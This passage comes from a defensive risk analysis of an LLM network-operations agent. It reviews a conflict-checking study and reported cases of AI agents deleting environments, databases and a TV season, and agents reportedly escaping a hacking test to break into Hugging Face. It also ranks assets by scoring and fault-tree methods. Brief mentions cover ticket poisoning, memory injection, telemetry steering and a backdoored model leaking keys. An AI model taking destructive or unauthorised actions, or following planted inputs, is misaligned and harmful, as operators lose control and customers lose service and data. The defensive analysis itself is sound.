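LLMs make mistakes when they check a new network rule for conflicts with existing ones before it is applied, even when no attacker is involved. *NetInspector* (Zhang, Hu and Gu, 2026) tested how well LLMs catch these conflicts in intent-based networking, in which an operator states a goal in ordinary language and software turns it into rules. The paper assumes an honest operator who can't know every existing rule.

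In one kind of conflict, an existing rule blocks all student dormitories, and a new request allows one computer. That computer is in a dormitory, but its location is not in either text. A model that compares only the wording finds no overlap and approves the request.

The test set had 2,224 invented cases based on maps of three real networks, and 437 of the cases were violations. The next table shows some of the first results.

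| Checker | Violations missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, instructions only | 32% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, instructions only | 45% | 47% |
| GPT-4o-mini with similar examples | 58% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 tuned on examples | 57% | 5% |
| Random forest | 6% | 16% |

The random forest, a much older technique, combines the votes of many simple decision rules. With examples and tuning, the LLMs raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4o-mini did with instructions alone, but they missed more violations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models can reason about a conflict but lack facts such as which group a computer belongs to or which links its traffic crosses.

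NetInspector lets the model look up those facts with six tools before it gives a verdict. It reportedly missed about 3% of violations, but the results for individual models are worse, ranging from 19 missed out of 437 (4%) with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 116 (27%) with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

The paper's abstract gives a miss rate of 35% to 48% for tuned LLMs, but its evaluation section gives the same range for three older checkers that don't use LLMs. One of those checkers is built around the random forest that missed only 6% in the first test. The definition of a violation is also debatable in places. For example, the model has to report a conflict when a group's guaranteed minimum speed and its maximum speed add up to the link's capacity, even though a maximum doesn't reserve any capacity. The cases are synthetic, and the researchers expect more misses in real networks.

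Even so, every LLM in the first test missed about a third of the violations or more. If the example provider used an LLM to compare each draft with its standing rules, it should expect the LLM to miss some conflicts even when no ticket is hostile. People caused the same kind of problem at Rogers, where the staff who deleted the filter meant only to tidy up.

Like the execution gate, NetInspector depends on the data it consults. Its model takes every fact from one store, which holds the network map, group memberships, access rules and speed limits. Someone who removed the computer from the dormitory group in that store could get the request approved. The NetInspector paper treats the store as ground truth and does not study deliberate attacks.

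### Agents that damaged live systems

A few reports from 2025 and 2026 describe AI agents damaging live systems. The incident closest to network operations was an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to *Financial Times* reporting that DIGIT summarises, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system in December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the disruption lasted 13 hours. Capacity reports that people familiar with the matter linked AI tools to at least two outages that month.

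AWS disputes the cause, telling Reuters that the event was brief and resulted from "user error", namely misconfigured access controls, and not from AI. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* adds that Kiro normally needs approval from two people but had inherited its operator's higher permissions. Both accounts indicate that the agent had more access than anyone intended, but they differ on whether that was a failure of the agent. Either way, a provider faces the risk that an agent using an engineer's login can avoid the approval its own account would require.

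*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that a coding agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* adds that the agent had run into an obstacle before it deleted the storage volume. An engineer could not have intervened within nine seconds, so only a limit on the agent's permissions could have prevented the loss.

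The cause of another loss remains unclear. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* relays a Swedish newspaper's claim that an agent with access to a production server erased a finished television season in 2026. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and a failed backup, but its programme director did not entirely rule out AI, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*.

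Agents have also damaged other companies' systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test of their hacking skills, collected exposed passwords and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's account, cited in AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*.

None of these was a network operations agent, and there seems to be no published case of one causing an outage or a leak. One reason may be that such products are new. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog lists recent announcements, including six Nokia agents that help network staff find the causes of faults, one of them for routers. Operators also have little reason to publish small failures, and they may not know when an engineer made a change on an agent's advice.

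The better-documented cases have a similar bias. Facebook and Rogers published explanations of their outages because millions of people had noticed, while an engineer who reverses a bad change after two minutes writes no public report. Outage reports also leave out the changes that went well. If a provider makes 10,000 changes a year and one causes a serious outage, the failure rate is 0.01%, but a collection of outage reports contains only that one change. The reports are good evidence of how bad a configuration error can get but poor evidence of how often one happens.

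Breach reports cover only discovered intrusions. The NSA says investigators still lack important information about how the intruders first got in, so the known cases may overrepresent methods that leave traces.

Better records would settle some disputes over agents. Help Net Security reports that Bilal and colleagues want evaluations of operations agents to include the sequence of tool calls and how often agents violate the gate. If operators published the same details after an incident, outsiders could see whether the agent chose the harmful action, an engineer asked for it, or a permission allowed something that a rule should have forbidden.

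## Ranking assets by scored impact and likelihood

A provider with a limited budget has to consider both how much harm a compromised asset can do and how easily someone can compromise it, for example when choosing between cleaning its telemetry and replacing the agent's standing login. Standards bodies and researchers have published several scoring methods for such decisions.

### Impact levels, with the highest one kept

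The simplest method comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which wrote it for federal agencies. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199, defines three levels of impact. Low means a limited adverse effect, moderate a serious one, and high a severe or catastrophic one, such as an organisation losing one of its primary functions. An agency gives each type of information three ratings:

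SC = {(confidentiality, c), (integrity, i), (availability, a)}

SC is the security category, and c, i and a are the levels of harm if confidentiality, integrity or availability fails. A system that holds several types of information takes the highest level for each property. In one of NIST's examples, a power plant's control system holds live sensor data and routine administrative records. Losing the integrity or availability of the sensor data would have a high impact, while the records rate low on all three properties. The system therefore rates low for confidentiality and high for the other two. The managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because an intruder could misuse details of the system itself.

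Keeping the highest level ensures that mild harms don't hide a severe one. But if the example provider rated its whole agent this way, the agent would be rated high under all three headings, because it reads passwords and changes routers. That rating would justify strong protection for the agent but wouldn't show which of the eight assets to protect first. The levels also leave out likelihood, and NIST intends agencies to combine them with information about threats and vulnerabilities.

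### Likelihood in two steps

NIST's *Special Publication 800-30*, a guide to risk assessment, defines risk as a function of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. The assessor chooses a period, such as the next year, and estimates how likely it is that someone starts an attack, then how likely the attack is to cause harm once started. If both estimates are probabilities, they combine by multiplication:

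P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(harm | attempt)

Risk = P(harm) × impact

The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* applies the two steps to attacks that flood a website with traffic. In an invented example, 20 attacks a year, each with a one in ten chance of causing downtime, would mean an average of two outages a year. A common error is to average the two likelihoods instead of multiplying them. A provider that rates the likelihood of an attack 1 out of 5 and the likelihood of its success 5 out of 5 would get 3, but harm from an attack can't be more likely than the attack.

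For the provider's agent, the first estimate depends mainly on who can write to an asset, and attack experiments inform the second. NIST treats the worst-case impact as an upper bound for a single risk, but warns that the bound may not hold when several risks occur together or one occurs repeatedly. For example, a risk could occur repeatedly if a customer can submit a hostile ticket every day.

NIST's report IR 8179 describes criticality analysis, which starts from the organisation's main functions and assesses how important each system or component is to them. This analysis concerns impact more than likelihood. *AI Native Asset Intelligence* (Engelberg, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) describes NIST's documents on criticality and enterprise risk as linking priority to mission importance, business impact and response planning.

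Engelberg and colleagues' own system turns a similar idea into a score between 0 and 1. It calculates an asset's exposure from faulty settings and possible attack paths, then adjusts the result for anomalies, blast radius, business function and data sensitivity. Each additional piece of evidence adds less to the score, so going from one attack path to three raises it more than going from 30 to 40. They ran the system on 131,625 resources and found that the scores responded to changes in the inputs as intended. This doesn't show that the highest-scoring assets are the ones attackers go on to damage.

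### OWASP's score for flaws in agents

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, has a scoring system for agents called AIVSS. Its version 0.8 appeared in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. OWASP then adds part of the remaining distance to 10, depending on the agent's abilities:

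Uplift = (10 − B) × (F / 10) × T

Score = (B + uplift) × M

B is the CVSS score. F is the sum of ten factors, including autonomy, tools and memory, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. M is 1 if protection is weak, 0.83 if it is partial, and 0.67 if it is strong and the operator has tested it.

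The example provider's agent might rate 1 for language that drives its actions, for broad use of context and for long-term memory. It might rate 0.5 for its tools, its variability and its opacity. It rates 0 for autonomy, because an engineer approves each change, and for the other three factors. F is then 4.5. OWASP gives a base score of 5.8 to an example in which an insider poisons an agent's document store. The same flaw at the provider would score:

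5.8 + (4.2 × 0.45 × 0.97) = 7.6

Strong protection would lower the score from 7.6 to 5.1. If the provider removed the engineer's approval, which every hostile ticket has to get past, the autonomy factor would rise from 0 to 1, but the unprotected score would rise only from 7.6 to 8.0. The increase is small because the formula gives all ten factors equal weight, although approval matters far more to this provider than whether the agent's wording varies.

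The scores also bunch together. Seven of OWASP's ten worked examples fall in its top band, "Critical" (9.0 and above), and OWASP advises treating scores within a band as equal. Strong protection multiplies a score by 0.67, which caps it at 6.7 ("Medium"), although OWASP calls this factor provisional. The method helps decide whether a flaw needs attention and shows when the agent's freedom is a bigger problem than the flaw itself. However, it scores flaws rather than assets, so a provider would have to assign each flaw to an asset before using the scores to rank assets.

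An article on DEV Community, a site where programmers publish tutorials, gives a different AIVSS formula, (B + F) / 2 × T, which averages the flaw's score with the agent's. With that formula, a flaw rated 9.4 would score only 6.7 in the provider's agent, compared with 9.7 under version 0.8. The averaging treats a severe flaw as milder because the agent is cautious.

### Published scores for a network-monitoring agent

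Zambare and colleagues scored ten threats to their prototype network-monitoring agent with a simpler formula:

R = P × I × E

P is likelihood, I is impact, and E is exploitability, meaning how easily an attacker can carry out the threat. Each is 1, 2 or 3.

| Score | Threats |
|---|---|
| 27 | Exhausting the agent's resources |
| 18 | Manipulating its reasoning steps; exploiting its planning; exploiting one agent through another |
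| 12 | Steering it through its inputs; altering its memory; misusing critical systems; compromising its suppliers |
| 9 | Shifting its goals; poisoning its knowledge base |

The ranking is coarse because the ten threats have only four distinct scores. Its top and bottom entries also fit the evidence poorly. Resource exhaustion ranks first, although the researchers' overload test delayed the agent's updates by only a few seconds. Knowledge base poisoning ranks last because the researchers rated its exploitability low, but the attack by Zou and colleagues needed only a few planted passages, and any customer of the example provider can file tickets.

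Likelihood and exploitability also overlap. A threat that is hard to carry out is less likely to happen, so multiplying by both counts the difficulty twice. Zambare and colleagues use 9 to illustrate a high-priority score, but 9 is the lowest score in their results.

### Criteria for an agent's assets

A provider that ranks its own assets needs criteria specific enough for two engineers to reach similar scores. It also needs a separate impact score for each of the three harms.

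| Level | Disruption | Policy violation | Data leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No customer notices | A record is late | Nothing an outsider could use |
| 2 | One customer, for minutes | A forbidden change, soon undone | Working details, such as maintenance times |
| 3 | One router's customers, for hours | A forbidden change that stays hidden | One customer's password, or many customers' addresses |
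| 4 | A whole region, for hours | Outsiders gain access to a protected system | Many customers' passwords, or the network's design |
| 5 | Most of the network | Any change can pass as authorised | Passwords that open most routers |

Likelihood is the chance that someone compromises the asset within a year, and it depends mostly on who can write to it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that control over one component, such as a ticket, usually gives an attacker weaker control over the whole. The likelihood scale therefore covers access to the asset, and the impact scores have to reflect how much an attacker can do with it:

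1. Only an outside supplier, or someone who breaks into the supplier, can alter it.
2. An attacker needs a stolen login or a break-in at the provider.
3. Staff can damage it through an honest mistake.
4. Outsiders can reach it indirectly, through the agent.
5. Outsiders can write to it directly.

Detectability runs from 1, when an alarm sounds at once, to 5, when every routine check still passes. Reversibility runs from 1, when engineers can undo the damage in minutes, to 5, when they can hardly undo it. These two scores help separate assets that otherwise tie. Multiplying them in would count the same harm twice, as with exploitability, because damage that is hard to notice and undo already counts as longer disruption.

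The autonomy rung applies to the whole agent, so it can't distinguish one asset from another. But it changes what all the other scores mean, so the provider has to score its assets again whenever the agent moves to a different rung.

### Scores for the example provider

These illustrative scores apply to a planner–executor agent whose model runs at a supplier, with an engineer approving each change. Another reader of the same evidence could reasonably set many of them one level higher or lower.

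| Asset | Disruption | Policy violation | Data leakage | Likelihood | Detectability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration state | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Telemetry | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Retrieval sources | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Prompts and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Model weights | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Credentials and tool permissions | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
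| Approval and policy records | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Audit logs and rollback copies | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The next table gives the main reasons.

| Asset | Evidence for the impact scores | Evidence for the other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration state | Rogers lost service across Canada; Salt Typhoon used a stolen file to enter another network | Rogers staff caused the outage by tidying up; a false master copy passes later comparisons |
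| Telemetry | False readings can prompt a change or make a bad one look successful | Anyone can send traffic, and AIOpsDoom succeeded in 90% of trials; new readings replace false ones |
| Retrieval sources | In *NetInjectBench*, documents steered agents into forbidden changes; tickets hold customers' passwords | Customers write tickets; copies survive in the index and the agent's notes |
| Prompts and memory | A false note can shape many later proposals, but approval still applies | MINJA planted entries through ordinary queries; a false note looks like the agent's own record |
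| Model weights | A backdoored model leaked a key whenever it had the tools | Few people can reach a hosted model; the altered model passed ordinary tests |
| Credentials and tool permissions | One controller login reaches 200 routers | Outsiders can't write to them; the gateway logs their use |
| Approval and policy records | A forged record passes every check in the gate | Forging one takes a stolen login |
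| Audit logs and rollback copies | Missing copies prolong an outage; stolen ones contain router passwords | Hash chains reveal edits; a lost copy may be the only one |

Configuration state and rollback copies have equal leakage scores because a copy of a router's settings contains the same passwords as the router. NIST applies a similar rule to system information such as routing tables and password files, which need as much protection as the most sensitive user information on the system.

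Telemetry and retrieval sources both have a highest impact of 4 and a likelihood of 5, but they differ in reversibility. False counters stop mattering once the provider has accurate ones, whereas copies of a hostile ticket can outlast the original. The provider would therefore rank retrieval sources slightly above telemetry.

### Why multiplying ranks can reverse the order

Many organisations rank assets by multiplying impact by likelihood. They often display the scores in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Telemetry, with impact 4 and likelihood 5, scores 20, while credentials, with impact 5 and likelihood 2, score 10, so the provider would spend on telemetry first.

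This calculation relies on the step from level 4 to level 5 being as large as the step from 1 to 2. The definitions above don't support that, since losing most of the network is far worse than losing one region. Suppose the five impact levels stand for costs of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, in any unit of money. Telemetry then scores 30 × 5 = 150 and credentials score 100 × 2 = 200, so credentials rank above telemetry instead of below it.

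| Asset | Highest impact × likelihood | Cost × likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration state | 15 | 300 |
| Telemetry | 20 | 150 |
| Retrieval sources | 20 | 150 |
| Prompts and memory | 12 | 40 |
| Model weights | 4 | 30 |
| Credentials and tool permissions | 10 | 200 |
| Approval and policy records | 10 | 200 |
| Audit logs and rollback copies | 10 | 200 |

Likelihood levels are ranks too, and replacing them with probabilities can reverse the order again. If level 5 means a 90% chance of harm per year and level 2 means 3%, telemetry scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 and credentials score 0.03 × 100 = 3. In general, telemetry comes first if the ratio of its probability of harm to that of credentials is greater than the ratio of credentials' cost to its own, which is 100/30, or about 3.3, in this example.

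Tampering causes harm only if the engineer who reviews the agent's proposals approves a bad one. Suppose outsiders try to mislead the agent through its logs in 90% of years, the agent believes them 90% of the time, and the engineer approves the resulting draft 10% of the time. The chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1%, which gives an expected impact of 2.4. A thief who takes the login in 3% of years and causes harm 90% of the time gives an expected impact of 2.7. These results are too close to rank, because every input is invented except the 90% rate at which the agent believes misleading logs, and that rate comes from web applications rather than routers.

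The result depends heavily on how often the engineer approves a bad draft. If the engineer approves 20% of bad drafts, the expected cost for telemetry doubles to 4.9 and telemetry ranks first. If the provider removed the engineer and ran the agent in a closed loop, and the gate's limits did not stop the change, that expected cost would reach 24. The provider would therefore learn more about the ranking by testing the engineers with deliberately wrong drafts than by debating further whether telemetry is a 4 or a 5.

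### Criticism of risk matrices, and the replies

Besides reversing rankings, scoring by levels often gives unlike risks the same score, because a grid with five levels on each side has 25 cells but only 14 different products. Impact 5 with likelihood 2 and impact 2 with likelihood 5 both score 10, but at the costs above they come to 200 and 15. The provider's assets are prone to this error because the ones outsiders can easily reach tend to do less damage if compromised than the ones the provider guards closely.

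Some published criticism of these methods comes from the bodies that issue them. NIST says that using only a few levels makes it hard to prioritize the reported risks, and that experts who rely on their own experience may give significantly different ratings. It also criticizes numerical methods, because a precise figure can hide a subjective judgement. OWASP warns that its scores give a ranking but don't measure the size of the differences, so people should not average them.

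The main reply is that the alternatives also have drawbacks. NIST notes that levels help assessors explain risks to decision makers, and that the expert time and tools needed for a numerical assessment can outweigh its benefits. It recommends clear definitions, examples for each level, a written reason for every rating, and a fixed table for combining ratings. These steps make two assessors more likely to agree, but they don't prevent the reversal, because both assessors can follow the same table and get the same wrong order.

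NIST and OWASP also disagree about how to read scores near a boundary between bands. On a scale from 0 to 100 with bands of 36–70 and 71–85, NIST considers the difference between 70 and 71 insignificant and the difference between 36 and 70 significant. OWASP tells users to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal because they share a band, but to act on the difference between 6.8 and 7.2. NIST's reading makes more sense for ranking assets, because the provider's risk does not change suddenly at a boundary chosen for convenience.

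A practical compromise is to keep the five levels but attach a cost range and a probability range to each. NIST suggests ranges as one way to report uncertainty. If credentials score 1 to 8 and telemetry scores 1 to 15, the provider should treat them as tied. Model weights, at 0.1 to 0.5, would still rank clearly below both.

All of these scores rate each asset by itself, whereas dependency maps and fault trees can also represent harm that spreads to the assets that rely on it.

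### A separate ranking for each harm

Averaging an asset's three impact scores can hide its most serious impact. Approval and policy records score 4, 5 and 2, and retrieval sources score 3, 4 and 4, so both average 3.7. But a forged approval can make any change look authorised, which is the worst policy violation on the scale. The average hides this because a stolen approval calendar leaks very little, and that low score offsets the high one.

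Keeping only the highest score avoids this, but it creates other ties. Credentials rate 5 for every harm and approval records rate 5 for one, yet both end up with a 5. The provider can keep the three harms apart instead, as FIPS 199 does with confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST's risk guide also allows an assessor to express a risk as several values, one for each type of impact. With the same costs and likelihoods as before, the separate scores are:

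| Asset | Disruption | Policy violation | Data leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration state | 300 | 90 | 300 |
| Telemetry | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| Retrieval sources | 50 | 150 | 150 |
| Prompts and memory | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Model weights | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Credentials and tool permissions | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Approval and policy records | 60 | 200 | 6 |
| Audit logs and rollback copies | 60 | 20 | 200 |

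Approval records tie for first for policy violation but rank last for data leakage. Credentials rank first or second for all three harms, so a provider that can protect only one asset could choose them without deciding which harm matters most. A provider whose contracts penalise outages would use the first column and protect configuration state, while one that handles medical customers' traffic might start with the third column.

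Separate rankings also need separate likelihoods, which this table leaves out for simplicity. Telemetry has a likelihood of 5 because outsiders can write to it, but reading the stored flow records requires a break-in, which has a likelihood of 2. Using 2 lowers telemetry's leakage score from 50 to 20 and moves it from fifth place to seventh. The three columns score impact on a single scale, so a provider could add up the impacts for each asset. But that would treat an hour without service and a stolen password as interchangeable, and the provider's managers, lawyers and customers may disagree about how to weigh one against the other.

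## Ranking assets by what depends on them

Scores rate each asset separately, but an attacker may need to compromise two of them to do any harm. At the example provider, a forged approval has no effect until somebody submits a harmful change for it to approve. A hostile ticket cannot alter router 47 as long as the execution gate finds no matching approval. To rank assets by how they depend on one another, the provider maps which assets can influence others, finds the combinations whose compromise is enough to cause a harm, and calculates how much compromising each asset changes the probability of that harm.

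### Drawing which asset influences which

| Asset | What it influences directly |
|---|---|
| Telemetry | The agent's notes and proposals; the engineer's view of a fault |
| Retrieval sources | The agent's notes and proposals; the engineer's view of a request |
| Prompts and memory | The agent's proposals; tickets, through the closing notes |
| Model weights | Everything the agent writes |
| Credentials and tool permissions | Configuration state, and anything else the login can reach |
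| Approval and policy records | The gate's decision |
| Configuration state | Telemetry; the gate's check on invariants; the next rollback copy |
| Audit logs and rollback copies | The time it takes to trace and undo a change |

An attack graph adds the attacker's actions to a map like this. Its nodes are conditions, such as "the agent believes the ticket", and its arrows are the actions that lead from one condition to the next. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) traces the idea to Phillips and Swiler. Sheyner and colleagues later generated the graphs automatically, and the MulVAL tool derived them from logical rules to cover larger networks. *An Integrated Cyber-Physical Risk Assessment Framework for Worst-Case Attacks* (2023) defines the critical path as the feasible route to the target that takes the least effort.

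The map contains a loop because the agent may later retrieve its own closing note. Probabilities are much easier to calculate without loops, so the rest of the example treats "someone has compromised the retrieval sources" as a single event, regardless of how it happened.

### The combinations that cause a harm

A fault tree works backwards from one unwanted event, called the top event. According to *Formal Dependability Modeling and Analysis* (2016), the tree connects this event to its causes through gates. An OR gate means that one cause is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them have to occur. (These gates are symbols in a diagram, unrelated to the execution gate.) A cut set is a combination of causes that produces the top event. It is minimal if no smaller part of it would produce the event.

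The top event is a router applying a harmful configuration. Six assets can contribute to it. Telemetry, retrieval sources, prompts (with memory) and model weights can lead the agent to propose the harmful configuration. Someone who steals the write credentials can apply it directly. Approval records matter only if something checks them.

If the agent applies its own proposals without a gate, there are five minimal cut sets of one asset each, because compromising any one of the four steering assets or the credentials is enough. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* calls a cut set of size one a single point of failure. With a gate, the credentials are still a single point of failure, since an attacker who steals them can log in to a router without passing the gate. Each of the other four cut sets becomes a pair, consisting of a steering asset and the approval records.

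*BFL* (2022) describes the reverse idea, the minimal path set, which is a set of parts that guarantees safety as long as they all remain sound, with no part that could be left out. With a gate, there are two such sets. One contains the credentials and the approval records, and the other contains the credentials and all four steering assets. Outsiders can write to several of the steering assets, so the provider can realistically keep only the first set sound.

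### Birnbaum importance without a gate

The cut sets show which assets matter but not how much. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, describe a measure that Zygmund Birnbaum proposed in 1969:

I(i) = P(harm | i compromised) − P(harm | i not compromised)

The following probabilities are illustrative. Each is the chance that, within a year, someone compromises the asset and uses it to steer the agent or to make or approve a bad change. The calculation assumes for now that these events are independent.

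| Telemetry | Retrieval sources | Prompts | Weights | Approval records | Write credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Without a gate, the provider avoids a bad change only if the other five assets all stay sound, so the approval records drop out:

P(bad change) = 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.548

If someone has compromised the telemetry, a bad change is certain. Otherwise, its probability is 1 − 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.355. The importance of telemetry is the difference, 0.645. The same calculation gives 0.461 for credentials and 0 for approval records, which nothing reads.

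### How the gate changes the order

With a gate, let s be the chance that at least one of the four steering assets is compromised:

s = 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.539

A bad change now needs stolen credentials, or a steered agent together with a false approval:

P(bad change) = 1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.539 × 0.02) = 0.031

The gate makes a bad change about 18 times less likely and reverses the ranking of the assets. If someone can forge approvals, the probability of a bad change returns to 0.548, as if there were no gate. If nobody can, a bad change requires stolen credentials, and its probability is 0.02. The importance of approval records is therefore 0.528. The importance of telemetry falls to 0.013, because compromising it raises the probability of a bad change only from 0.027 to 0.040.

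The last two columns of the next table show how far the probability of a bad change would fall, in percentage points, if nobody could compromise the asset. Haugen and Rausand call this the improvement potential, and it equals the importance multiplied by the probability that the asset is compromised.

| Asset | Importance, no gate | Importance, gate | Improvement, no gate | Improvement, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
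| Telemetry | 0.645 | 0.013 | 19.4 | 0.39 |
| Retrieval sources | 0.645 | 0.013 | 19.4 | 0.39 |
| Prompts | 0.475 | 0.010 | 2.4 | 0.05 |
| Weights | 0.456 | 0.009 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Approval records | 0 | 0.528 | 0 | 1.06 |
| Write credentials | 0.461 | 0.989 | 0.9 | 1.98 |

Without a gate, weights and credentials have nearly the same Birnbaum importance, although the example makes stolen credentials twice as likely as compromised weights. Birnbaum importance depends only on the rest of the tree, not on how likely the asset itself is to fail, which Haugen and Rausand say may be regarded as a weakness. Improvement potential includes that likelihood, so it is a better guide to spending, while Birnbaum importance better identifies the assets the provider must never let fail.

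Politecnico di Milano's *Importance Measures* (2025) similarly distinguishes parts whose failure contributes significantly to the risk from parts that are important for preventing it. Telemetry without a gate belongs to the first group, while approval records belong mainly to the second because they rarely fail but restrict everything the steering assets could do.

Criticality importance is useful after an incident because it gives the probability that a particular part caused the failure, given that the failure has happened. With the gate in place, it is 65% for write credentials (0.0198 / 0.0306), so engineers who find an unexplained change should check those credentials first.

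### Leakage through read tools

The gate examines changes, so it doesn't stop leaks that involve no change. For example, a steered agent might put a password in its closing note on a customer's ticket, or a thief with the write login might read the settings. If the same five assets lead to leakage with the same probabilities, the probability of a leak is 0.548 with or without the gate. Telemetry and retrieval sources rank first at 0.645 and approval records last at 0, as they do for a bad change without a gate.

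The provider could put a second check on whatever leaves the agent, for example by blocking notes that contain passwords or addresses from other customers. If the check missed one leak in ten, the probability would be:

1 − 0.98 × (1 − 0.539 × 0.1) = 0.073

Credentials would then come first for this harm too, followed by the rules the check uses. A leak can also bypass the agent, because anyone who steals the rollback copies has the routers' passwords. The copies therefore form a cut set of their own. At a 2% chance of theft, they would be exactly as important for leakage as write credentials.

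### Adding recovery time

Audit logs and rollback copies don't appear in the tree for a bad change because losing them doesn't cause one. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) run into the same problem in a risk analysis of a healthcare assistant in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*. They leave logging and audits out of their exploitability scores because these controls shorten an attack and limit its damage but don't make it harder to carry out.

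The provider can bring them into the ranking by multiplying the probability of a bad change by how long it lasts. In the earlier example of a bad access-list change on router 47, an outage took 20 minutes with the log and the rollback copy intact. A missing log added 85 minutes and a missing copy added 55. If each has a 2% chance of being missing, the average outage is:

20 + 0.02 × 85 + 0.02 × 55 = 22.8 minutes

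The importance of an asset is now the difference it makes to the expected minutes of outage per year, with the gate in place.

| Asset | Importance in minutes |
|---|---|
| Write credentials | 22.6 |
| Approval records | 12.0 |
| Audit log | 2.6 |
| Rollback copies | 1.7 |
| Telemetry, retrieval sources | 0.3 each |
| Prompts, weights | 0.2 each |

The log and the rollback copies rank above all four steering assets, although neither can cause a bad change. Their rank depends on how many routers the change reaches. If software can restore all 200 routers at once from sound copies, but engineers would otherwise have to rebuild them by hand, losing the copies would add far more than 55 minutes to the outage. With these inputs, the copies rank above write credentials once losing the copies would add more than about 33 hours, which is roughly how long six engineers would take to rebuild 200 routers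 at an hour each.

This calculation assumes that the loss of the copies is unrelated to the attack. A thief with the controller login would want to delete them first, so the provider should keep them on a system that this login cannot reach.

### Changing the estimates

All six probabilities are guesses, so the ranking is useful only if it holds when they change. The next table varies one estimate at a time, except in the third row, which divides all four steering probabilities by ten. The three importance columns assume a gate.

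| Case | Bad change, no gate | Bad change, gate | Telemetry | Approval records | Write credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 0.548 | 0.031 | 0.013 | 0.528 | 0.989 |
| Telemetry 0.05 instead of 0.3 | 0.387 | 0.027 | 0.013 | 0.367 | 0.993 |
| Steering assets ten times safer | 0.083 | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.063 | 0.999 |
| Approval records 0.2 instead of 0.02 | 0.548 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.528 | 0.892 |
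| Write credentials 0.1 instead of 0.02 | 0.585 | 0.110 | 0.012 | 0.485 | 0.989 |

The order of the last three columns is the same in every row. If only the approval estimate changed, telemetry would overtake approval records once the chance of a false approval passed about 82%, when the gate would hardly be working. The probability of a bad change is much less stable, varying from 0.021 to 0.126 with a gate, so the provider should not quote it as a forecast.

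The provider can also rank the assets without probabilities. The University of Oslo course notes *STK3405* define a component's structural importance as the share of possible combinations of the other components' states in which that component decides the outcome. For each asset, the other five can each be sound or compromised, which gives 32 combinations. Credentials decide the outcome in 17 of them, approval records in 15, and each steering asset in one. Without a gate, the five assets that matter rank equally.

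Rausand says in *System Reliability Theory* that importance measures can give a coarse ranking and help people focus on the top contributors. Haugen and Rausand suggest starting with rough estimates, calculating Birnbaum's measure, and then looking for better data mainly on the events that score highest. For this provider, that means investigating how someone could steal a write login or obtain a false approval. Refining the estimate for model weights would hardly change the result.

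### When one cause affects two assets

Independence is the weakest assumption in the calculation. The approval figure of 0.02 covers forged records, but a hostile ticket that misleads the agent may also mislead the engineer who reads it. Suppose the engineer approves 10% of the bad drafts that a steered agent produces. A steered agent then gets an approval, forged or mistaken, with probability 1 − 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.118, and the chance of a bad change becomes:

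1 − 0.98 × (1 − 0.539 × 0.118) = 0.082

This is 2.7 times the figure for independent events. Credentials still have the highest importance, at 0.936, and retrieval sources rise from 0.013 to 0.076. But the ranking by improvement potential changes. Removing every hostile ticket would now lower the probability by 2.3 points, compared with 1.9 for removing credential theft. If the engineer approved no bad drafts, it would fall by 5.2 points. With the original estimates, removing hostile tickets lowers the probability more than removing credential theft once the engineer approves more than about 8% of bad drafts.

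Shared infrastructure can do the same. Many companies keep tickets and change approvals in one product. Someone who breaks into that system can write both the misleading ticket and the approval, so the pair the gate relied on becomes a single point of failure with an importance of 0.969. If there is a further 1% chance of such a break-in, the chance of a bad change rises from 0.031 to 0.040.

In *Assessing Cyber-Physical Security in Industrial Control Systems*, Barrère and Hankin (2019) note that security measures often protect several components in overlapping ways, which makes the critical ones harder to find. Their method looks for the components and security measures that an attacker could compromise with the least effort to disrupt a vital asset. At the provider, a login server that protects both the controller and the change-management system would be one of those measures, although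 it isn't among the eight assets.

### Where the two rankings disagree

The scored table multiplied the cost of each asset's worst harm by the likelihood that someone would compromise it.

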